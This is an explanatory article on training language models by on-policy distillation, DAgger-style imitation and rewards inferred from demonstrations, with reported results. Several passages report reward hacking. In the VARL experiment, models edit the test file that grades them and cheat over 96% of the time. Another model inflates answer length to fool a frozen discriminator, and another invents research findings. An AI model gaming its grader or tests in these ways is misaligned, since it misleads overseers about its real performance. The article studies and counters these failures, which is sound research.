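The T²ε bound is discouraging for long outputs. If a model departs from the demonstrator on one token in 1,000 and writes 1,000 tokens, the bound allows 1,000² × 0.001 = 1,000 bad tokens, which is the whole answer. For the bound to guarantee that at most 1% of a 10,000-token answer is bad, the model could depart only once in a million tokens.

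The real damage is usually smaller because many departures are harmless, such as writing "begin" for "start". The newer bound for log-loss cloning also depends on the total reward, not the length. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, that total is 1 however long the answer is. Foster and colleagues therefore expect that the accumulating errors people observe come from imperfect training, for example due to the network design or the data, rather than from next-token prediction itself.

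Their argument is weaker when a small model copies a large one, because the small model may be unable to represent the large one's policy. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that a learner could in principle still avoid the growth in error, but that no computationally efficient method can reduce it beyond a certain limit.

### How on-policy distillation works

1. Start with a learner that already writes passable answers, usually after fine-tuning on fixed ones.
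2. Give it a prompt and let it write an answer.
3. Run the demonstrator over that answer and record its probabilities for the next token at each position.
4. Move the learner's probabilities towards the demonstrator's at every position.
5. Repeat with new prompts.

Step 3 takes fairly little compute because the demonstrator processes the finished answer in a single pass and doesn't have to write anything. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) credits DAgger as an inspiration. Unlike DAgger's demonstrator, which gives one action per state, a language model gives a whole distribution over next tokens. On-policy distillation also usually discards each batch of answers after training on it, whereas DAgger keeps all its old data.

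Step 4 needs a measure of the gap between the two distributions. With π* for the demonstrator, π for the learner and s for the text so far, the two common choices are

- forward KL: Σᵥ π*(v | s) · log(π*(v | s) / π(v | s))
- reverse KL: Σᵥ π(v | s) · log(π(v | s) / π*(v | s))

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens v. In both cases, training averages the result over text that the learner wrote. Both are zero when the distributions are equal, but forward KL weights each token by the demonstrator's probability and reverse KL by the learner's.

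Suppose the sentence so far is "The meeting will". The next word could correctly be "start" or "begin", but not "stop". The table compares two imperfect learners.

| | start | begin | stop | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Learner A | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Learner B | 97% | 2% | 1% | 1.26 | 0.59 |

Forward KL is lower for learner A, which writes both good words but writes the wrong one 30% of the time. Learner B mostly writes just one of the good words and rarely writes the wrong one, so it has the lower reverse KL. The choice between the two measures matters mainly when the learner is too small to match the demonstrator exactly.

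Reverse KL is also easy to estimate from the tokens the learner wrote. Each token gets the reward log π* − log π, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then maximize the total reward. When learner A writes "stop", the reward is log(0.01/0.30) ≈ −3.4.

### Gains over training on fixed answers

In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) described distillation as imitation learning with a demonstrator that can be queried. A setting in their method controls how much of the training text the learner generates, and the rest comes from a fixed dataset. They trained T5 models with 77 million to 800 million parameters to imitate one with about 3 billion.

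Averaged over model sizes, the learners improved 2.1 times as much as with standard distillation in summarisation, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic. In summarisation, on-policy training on 5% of the articles, without human-written summaries, beat standard distillation on the full dataset with summaries. The best KL direction depended on the task. Forward KL did well in arithmetic, while reverse KL was much better for following general instructions.

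By 2026 the method had become a regular part of training large models. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, cites technical reports on Qwen3, MiMo, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 that describe using it. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces these results from the Qwen3 report, where AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition:

| Training | AIME 2024 score | GPU hours |
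|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers from a stronger model | 55.0% | not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Reinforcement learning on such problems typically gives one reward per answer, based on whether the final result is correct. On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, which helps to explain the tenfold saving. But the saving depends on having a strong demonstrator that has already been trained.

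Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar experiment. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on answers to 400,000 prompts brought it to 60% on the same test, and 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The lab estimates that reaching 70% with fixed answers alone would have taken about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation, but it extrapolated this from a trend and did not complete such a run.

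The demonstrator can also be an earlier version of the learner. The lab trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, and the model's score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original model raised the score back to 83%, and the model kept its new knowledge.

### Early tokens teach more than late ones

In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the learner treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for melting. The demonstrator, which answers the question correctly on its own, gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the misleading phrases. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text. Near the end of a flawed argument, the demonstrator's probabilities mostly reflect how such an argument would continue.

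*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured the effect with a 0.6-billion-parameter learner and a 4-billion-parameter demonstrator. Training on only the first 30% of each answer worked about as well as training on the whole answer, while training on only the last 30% taught the learner very little. The paper also had the demonstrator finish answers the learner had begun. As the learner's part got longer, the demonstrator reached the correct result less often, until it did hardly better than the learner.

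In DAgger's terms, recoverability is poor, which weakens the method's guarantee.

The paper's remedy is to give each token less weight as disagreement over earlier tokens accumulates. With a larger pair of models, the score on AIME 2025 after ten training steps was 42.4% without the weighting and 49.3% with it. By the end of training the scores were 48.0% and 49.7%, so the weighting mostly made learning faster.

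Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call the problem "reversed exposure bias" because the demonstrator is now the model that is given unfamiliar text. They found that the demonstrator gives the learner's tokens lower probabilities than the learner does, but this is weak evidence of the problem. The same would be true on average of a perfect demonstrator, because reverse KL is never negative. They also found that the demonstrator's predictions on learner-written text differ more from its predictions on its own text as the answer gets longer, which fits the drop in accuracy better.

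Their method monitors the learner's answer as it is generated. If the demonstrator assigns too low a probability to a reasoning step, the method returns to the last sound step and has the demonstrator continue from there. The training example keeps the learner's faulty step and adds the correction after it, so the learner also practices noticing mistakes. This improved results on reasoning tasks by about 3% on average.

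### When the demonstrator's errors transfer

A learner can also pick up the demonstrator's errors. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned demonstrators to end a list one item early in about 20% of their answers, an error the learners initially almost never made. Within 42 training steps, forward KL raised the learners' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points across four model families, while reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points.

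The reason is that a reverse-KL update changes a token's score in proportion to the probability the learner already gives it. If the learner makes the error 0.07% of the time and the demonstrator 20%, the initial update towards the error is about 50 times smaller than under forward KL. To test this explanation, the researchers scaled the reverse-KL update up to the size of the forward-KL update, but only at the point where the list could end early. The error then transferred in every run, for both pairs of models they tried.

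Reverse KL mostly delays transfer of the error. When training lasted five times as long, three of eight Qwen3 runs acquired it. Learners that already made the error in as few as 0.11% of their answers acquired it within the original 42 steps. The error did not appear in tests where Qwen3 always chose its most probable token, so Li and colleagues recommend also checking answers sampled at random from the model's probabilities.

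The same factor should make the learner slower to pick up good habits it lacks. This is a reason to fine-tune on fixed answers first, as Thinking Machines Lab does, and then use reverse KL.

### Distributional DAgger

A model that is already the strongest available has no better model to imitate. One solution is to use the same model as the demonstrator but give it extra information. For example, if the learner writes a program that crashes, the demonstrator is given the error message and assigns new probabilities to each token of the program. The learner is then trained to match these probabilities without being given the message.

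Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) propose one such method, DistIL, in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*. At each position in the learner's own text, DistIL minimises the cross-entropy −Σᵥ π*(v | s) · log π(v | s), which has the same gradient as forward KL when the demonstrator is fixed. Earlier methods used other measures, including reverse KL. The paper proves that a small step under reverse KL can make the learner worse even if the demonstrator is better than the learner.

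Its example has three possible answers with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The last two rows show the learner after an idealised step of size 0.1, ignoring higher-order terms.

| | Excellent (1) | Mediocre (0.5) | Bad (0) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 5% | 45% | 50% | 0.275 |
| Demonstrator | 30% | 5% | 65% | 0.325 |
| After a reverse-KL step | 6.3% | 38.6% | 55.2% | 0.256 |
| After a cross-entropy step | 7.5% | 41% | 51.5% | 0.280 |

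The learner gives the mediocre answer nine times as often as the demonstrator does. A reverse KL step strongly suppresses that answer, and most of the freed probability goes to the bad answer. The cross-entropy step instead moves every probability a tenth of the way to the demonstrator's. If training continued to the end in this example, reverse KL would also reach the demonstrator's policy, so the result is about the policies along the way. The guarantee for cross-entropy applies to a small step with the distribution of states held fixed.

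DistIL also counts disagreement later in the answer against each token, because an early choice may lead to text where the learner does badly. Removing the term for later disagreement made results worse in a materials science test. But Thinking Machines Lab found no practical benefit from accounting for later tokens in its own method, so the term's value may depend on the task or the loss.

The paper compares DistIL with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail signals. GRPO samples several answers to a question and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If every answer fails, the model learns nothing from that question. SDPO is an earlier self-distillation method that uses reverse KL.

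| Test | Before | GRPO | SDPO | DistIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, Qwen3-8B | 47.5% | 71.1% | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| Programming, Qwen3-8B | – | 40.5% | 46.7% | 48.2% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 50.3% | 50.3% | 49.6% | 55.3% |

In the programming test, DistIL and SDPO used execution errors, which GRPO could not use. For the mathematics test, the models trained on 738 problems so hard that GRPO never had a correct answer to reward, while DistIL and SDPO had the solutions. Fine-tuning directly on those solutions lowered the AIME score to 43.1%. The science test is the fairest comparison with GRPO because the only outside feedback was whether an answer was right, and DistIL used the learner's own successful attempts as the extra information.

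The approach assumes that the feedback makes the demonstrator better on average. A problem can also arise because the demonstrator knows more than the learner, which never gets the error message. Zhang lists this as one way such methods fail.

### Software agents

An agent that repairs software may take dozens of turns to search files, edit code and run tests. For this task, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, return to DAgger's original mixture, in which the demonstrator takes some turns and the learner takes the rest. The demonstrator's share falls during training. The method needs only the demonstrator's text, so the demonstrator can be a commercial model whose output probabilities are unavailable.

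The mixture helps most at the start, when a weak learner working alone soon gets stuck. After 3,000 training samples, the model trained with the mixture solved 20% of 100 test tasks, compared with 13% for on-policy distillation.

The final results are for two Qwen3 models on 466 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, with a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the demonstrator.

| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
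|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Fixed runs by the demonstrator | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger-style mixture | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The mixture leads on-policy distillation by about 17 or 18 problems for each model, which is promising but not large. The comparison with GRPO is less informative because GRPO trained on only 293 tasks, while the other methods had 2,338.

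The experiment also shows covariate shift directly. With fixed demonstrations, the reverse KL between learner and demonstrator on text from the learner's own runs fell to about 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With the mixture, it stayed near 0.10. After training with the mixture, the 4B agent submitted a solution in 98% of runs, up from 52%, and most of its remaining failures were incorrect fixes.

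### Labels without a stronger model

People can't serve as the demonstrator in on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines Lab's mathematics run used about 77,000 prompts with four answers to each. If every answer had 1,000 tokens, a person who labelled one token per second without stopping would need almost ten years. People can judge whole answers much faster, but that doesn't provide the per-token feedback that makes the method efficient.

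Some tasks provide labels for every step automatically. In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model that collects the passages needed to answer a question, one at a time. A wrong passage stays in the input for all later steps. For questions that need four passages, 70% of the states at the third step contained a wrong one. Across all questions, the model found a missing passage 67% of the time when the state contained no wrong passages and 28% of the time when it did.

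Some of that gap arises because mistakes happen on harder questions. When the researchers deleted the wrong passages from the contaminated states, success rose from 20.8% to 32.1%, so the mistakes themselves also accounted for part of the gap.

The training data list the passages that each question needs, so the correct action in any state is to fetch the next missing one. Qiu and colleagues trained the model half on clean states and half on states it had reached itself, which they collected again in every pass through the data. It then found complete sets of passages more often than a model trained only on clean states. Inserting wrong passages into clean states gave about half of this gain, and collecting the model's own states only once gave little more. The rest came from collecting those states again as the model changed.

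## Language models trained on rewards inferred from demonstrations

On-policy distillation needs the demonstrator's token probabilities, but often only finished answers are available. GAIL and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can learn from the answers alone, usually by using a discriminator's output as the reward.

Most of these methods treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as one action, so each answer gets a single reward. Best-of-N selection samples N answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest reward, with no further training. The reward can also be used to train the model with reinforcement learning, usually with a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

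### What demonstrations and comparisons reveal

Reward models for language models more often come from human comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out the probability model behind each kind of data:

- comparisons: P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))
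- demonstrations: π(A) = π₀(A) · exp(r(A)/β) / Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀ is the starting model, β measures how strongly the demonstrator's choices stay close to it, and the sum runs over every possible answer y. There are too many answers to list, so a discriminator uses a sample of the model's own answers instead.

Demonstrations and comparisons can give different rewards for the same answers. A reward inferred from demonstrations describes how the starting model has to change to match the demonstrator, while a reward inferred from comparisons describes what people prefer. Suppose a medical question has two good answers, one with a warning and one without. The starting model includes the warning 10% of the time and the demonstrator includes it 50% of the time. With β = 1, the reward inferred from the demonstrations is log 9 ≈ 2.2 higher for the answer with the warning. If people who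 compared the two answers chose each equally often, the rewards inferred from their comparisons would be equal.

Unlike a set of good answers, comparisons can also show which of two bad answers is worse. But a demonstration can contain a good answer that would never have come up for comparison because the model would never have written it. In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) also argue for demonstrations on the practical grounds that comparison labels are noisy and expensive, and that private data may be impossible to send to annotators.

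The main weakness of demonstrations is that the learner didn't write them. In a typical comparison, the same model wrote both answers, so the choice between them can't depend on who wrote them. But a discriminator that separates demonstrations from the model's answers can use any trace of the author. Wiliński and colleagues note that if we label every demonstration as preferred to the model's answer, the optimal score ranks answers by how much more likely the demonstrator is to write them than the model is. If the demonstrator opens with "Certainly" ten times as often as the model, that opening adds log 10 ≈ 2.3 to the score, regardless of whether people like it.

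### First experiments

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared ordinary fine-tuning with GAIL and with IQLearn, an IRL method that has no discriminator. Their version of IQLearn adds one term to the log loss for each token of a demonstration:

−log π(a | s) + λ · (log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′))².

In the maximum causal entropy model, the expression in brackets is the reward that the policy implies for that token. The extra term keeps these rewards small and links each token to the value of the text that follows. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary fine-tuning. The method can run on a fixed dataset, without generating new text.

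IQLearn gave small gains in accuracy and larger gains in the variety of answers. GAIL was harder to use. It worked on T5 models only when it started from a fine-tuned model, and it was very difficult to stabilise on PaLM 2. Also training IQLearn on the model's own text improved variety but hardly changed accuracy. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because a model that can only append text can't undo a mistake, so it has little to learn about recovering from one.

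They also checked whether the inferred rewards agreed with standard measures of quality. The rewards had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the word overlap between a summary and its reference, 0.43 with a similar measure for translations, and only 0.17 with whether a maths answer was correct. They attribute the low maths correlation to the fact that only the final number counts in that test, while the reward adds up over all the tokens. The results suggest that these rewards captured resemblance to the demonstrations much better than correctness.

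Sun and van der Schaar tried to stop the discriminator from identifying which model wrote an answer. Their demonstrations came from GPT-4, while the learners were much smaller models. They first fine-tuned the learner on the demonstrations, then trained a discriminator to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. Because both sets of answers came from versions of the same model, the discriminator could only use differences introduced by fine-tuning. They then used the discriminator's output as a fixed reward for best-of-N selection.

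| Test | Opponent | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Fine-tuned model without selection | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| Helpfulness | Selection by a reward from human comparisons | 32% | 30% | 38% |
| Harmlessness | Fine-tuned model without selection | 68% | 15% | 18% |
| Harmlessness | Selection by a reward from human comparisons | 42% | 35% | 23% |

The inferred reward therefore did about as well as one based on human comparisons. But GPT-4 also judged the answers, so it may have favoured those that resembled its own. The method also assumes that every change from fine-tuning was an improvement, and that more of the same change is better.

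### Learning to reason without an answer checker

Companies usually train reasoning models on problems where a program can check the final answer. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) replaced the checker with demonstrated answers. In their method, RARO, one language model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it receives that answer and the expert's answer without labels, reasons about them, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie.

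The critic gets a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy gets 1 when the critic picks the policy's answer. Both get a smaller reward if the critic declares a tie. If the critic gets 0.55 for a tie, one of the values Cai and colleagues tested, it should declare one whenever it is less than 55% confident in its choice. Without this option, the critic would have to guess between two equally good answers, making the policy's reward random.

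| Training | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poems preferred to the expert's, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

In Countdown, the model must combine four integers to make 24. DeepMath is a set of general maths problems. GPT-5 judged the poems. The demonstrations contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning on them could only teach the model to state answers. RARO let the model develop its own reasoning, and on Countdown it learned to try combinations, check them and backtrack.

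A Countdown answer is easy to check by arithmetic, but checking a DeepMath answer can be as hard as solving the problem. With 1.5-billion-parameter models, RARO scored 3 points lower than training with a checker on Countdown and nearly 10 points lower on DeepMath. RARO also depends on several stabilising measures. One is a store of past answers, which keeps the critic from forgetting them. Without it, accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning.

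### Safety categories and checkable rewards

Common hazards dominate the datasets used for safety training, so rare ones get little attention. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose DR-IRL, which uses IRL to learn a separate reward model for each of seven categories of harm from a balanced set of demonstrations. During reinforcement learning, it adjusts the rewards according to how difficult each example is and how the model responds to it. They report that DR-IRL produced safer models than every method they compared it with and that the models remained useful, which matters because a model can look safe by refusing everything.

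A discriminator can also supplement a checker. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) introduces VARL, whose reward is the discriminator's probability if the answer passes the check and zero otherwise. The first test was fixing bugs in Python programs, with human-written fixes as the demonstrations. Training on unit tests alone improved accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite whole programs. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as the human ones. With the discriminator alone, the edits stayed small but accuracy did not improve, since correctness, unlike edit size, is not directly visible in the demonstrations and has to be worked out.

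In a second test, the model wrote stories and a language model judged them against human-written stories. VARL raised the model's win rate from 2% to 22%. A model trained only on the judge's verdicts won slightly more often, but over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones.

In a third experiment, based on Countdown, the model could edit the test file that graded it. Models fine-tuned on demonstrations and then trained on the flawed test cheated more than 96% of the time. With VARL, the cheating rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

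The discriminator discourages cheating when demonstrations contain less of it than the learner's answers. In this test, another model wrote the demonstrations and cheated in 10% of them. Suppose the learner cheats 60% of the time, and ignore all other differences between answers. The best discriminator then gives a cheating answer a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6) ≈ 0.14 of being a demonstration, and an honest one 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 0.69. A correct honest answer therefore receives about five times as much reward as a successful cheat. If the two cheating rates were equal, the discriminator would not discourage cheating.

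### PARED step by step

Wiliński and colleagues restrict the discriminator to a few properties that a person can name. Their method is called PARED, short for Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations. It describes each answer by eight numbers:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, both from the model Gemma 3 27B
- the shares of five topics, which a statistical model identifies from the words in the answer
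- the length in tokens, divided by 2,048

The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all:

D = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b))),

where z is the list of terms, w their weights and b a constant. The reward is log D. PARED gives it once per answer, so GAIL's bias about run length does not arise.

In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations by answering each of 2,000 prompts once for adults and once for children. A single Qwen2.5-3B model learns to answer both audiences, with a separate discriminator for each.

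1. Sample answers from the starting model and fit each discriminator to separate them from the demonstrations.
2. Have the current model write several answers to each prompt, and calculate their features.
3. Refit the discriminators, giving half the weight to the original data and half to recent answers and their matching demonstrations.
4. Give each answer the reward log D.
5. Update the model by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty, and return to step 2.

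The discriminator can do no better than chance once the averages of all 44 terms match. It cannot distinguish a false answer from a true one with the same length, topics and Gemma scores.

Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model. It judged each pair in both orders, and the win rates exclude pairs where the two verdicts differed.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
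|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemma's two scores as the reward | 72.4% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then Gemma's two scores | 73.8% | – |

PARED worked best as a second stage after fine-tuning when there were 4,000 demonstrations. With 500, even PARED alone did better than fine-tuning, perhaps because a discriminator with so few weights needs little data.

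The last two rows show how much the demonstrations contributed. Without fine-tuning, PARED did no better than a reward that averaged Gemma's helpfulness and harmlessness scores, so those scores may account for most of its gain. After fine-tuning, PARED made the model better and the average made it worse, which suggests that PARED learned something from the demonstrations about how to balance the features. But when Wiliński and colleagues trained a small Gemma model instead of Qwen, the average did better than PARED after fine-tuning, reaching 75.9% compared with 61.8%.

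It is also unclear whether the gain after fine-tuning came from closer imitation. When PARED started from the original Qwen model, the measured distance between the learner's features and the demonstrator's fell by 69%. When it started from the fine-tuned model, the distance roughly tripled, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, although the judge preferred the resulting answers.

Despite its title, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* used models both to write the demonstrations and to judge the answers. Its experiments show that one model can learn from a second model's answers to produce answers that a third model, Gemini, rates more highly. Human demonstrations are likely to vary more in quality and style, and human judges might rate the answers differently. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that part of the gain may come from Gemini favoring certain styles or lengths.

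### How a learned reward gets exploited

PARED's named features can show how a model exploits its reward. Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminator once, froze it, and trained the fine-tuned model on the resulting reward. The discriminator had learned to rate longer answers as more likely to be demonstrations. During training, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. For the adult audience, this increase multiplies the discriminator's odds that an answer is a demonstration by more than ten, ignoring length's interactions with other features.

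By the end, the frozen discriminator ranked the learner's answers above the demonstrations about 92% of the time. The reward kept rising during this training, but the answers got worse, and the model's win rate against the original model fell from 79.0% to 58.1%.

Refitting corrects this, as it does when GAIL's learner overshoots. Once the answers are longer than the demonstrations, refitting lowers the reward for extra length. With refitting, the average length stayed near 650 tokens and the win rate reached 85.8%.

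Removing length from the features worked about as well. Without length, the win rate after fine-tuning was 83.7% with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% with refitting. However, someone has to identify the problem feature first. Refitting adjusts automatically, but only to differences that the features record, so it will not help if the learner starts inventing facts and Gemma's scores do not change.

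Discriminators that read the full text have similar problems. When Damani and colleagues trained a discriminator on complete stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the learner's stories swung up and down during training. They got better results by giving the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone.

Exploitation can also be much harder to detect than a change in length. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write research abstracts, using a frozen language model as the judge. They told the judge that real abstracts were biomedical and had it try to pick the real one from a pair. The learner's reward rose steadily, but 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. When the judge instead trained alongside the learner, using only real abstracts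 as examples, the learner wrote varied biomedical abstracts.

### Values or surface marks

PARED tests how much its discriminator depends on which model wrote an answer. It reports the AUC, the chance that the discriminator scores a random demonstration above a random answer from the comparison set, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.875 when GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations and a different model wrote the comparison answers. It fell to 0.676 when GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the instructions for demonstrations and the other with neutral instructions. Much of the original separation therefore probably came from differences between the models, but the discriminator could still detect some of the behaviour that the instructions asked for.

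The best evidence that inferred rewards can capture more than surface features is Bou and colleagues' Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). A separate language model, the judge, estimates whether a final answer came from the reference set. This estimate is the learner's only reward, apart from a requirement to follow the answer format. Bou and colleagues tested RAL on tasks with known correct answers, which they used only for evaluation.

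| Task | Fine-tuning | Training with a checker | RAL, smaller judge | RAL, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.9% |
| Countdown with an editable test | 44.9% | 85.8% | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Chemical formulas from molecular structures | 94.5% | 67.9% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

A learner can't reach 95% on multiplication by copying how the answers look. Bou and colleagues suggest that training works like a curriculum, because once the learner matches the superficial features, the judge has to rely on deeper differences. Larger judges gave better rewards, which fits this explanation. RAL trained for longer than the runs with a checker, so the table doesn't show that RAL learns faster or needs less computation. On the chemistry task, plain fine-tuning did better than both RAL and training with a checker.

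These results seem to conflict with the bug-fixing experiment, where a discriminator alone did not improve accuracy. One likely reason is the form of the answers. A product or a formula leaves little room for style, so a discriminator can distinguish answers almost only by whether they are correct. Programs give it many stylistic clues to use instead, and their errors may not be visible until someone runs them. Damani and colleagues also used a discriminator no larger than the learner, and small judges were often inadequate in RAL's experiments.

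Even a judge that recognises correct products in multiplication problems has not recovered a human value. The question and answer given to the judge are enough to determine whether a product is correct, but whether an answer is honest also depends on facts about the world that the judge may not have.

RAL's last experiment illustrates the difference. The learner wrote abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given their titles. Biomedical researchers then tried to tell each generated abstract from the real one. They chose wrongly 55% of the time, compared with 44% before the learner was trained and 21–37% for leading commercial models. A panel of language models chose wrongly less often, 35% of the time.

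The trained model's abstracts also had a more coherent scientific argument, with hypotheses based on preliminary findings and experiments designed to test them. But the model was given only the title, so it must have invented the findings. Real applicants report preliminary findings from work they have done, and the judge could not check whether the model's findings were real. Bou and colleagues propose giving both the model and the judge real results in future work, so that the judge could at least penalise an abstract that contradicts them.
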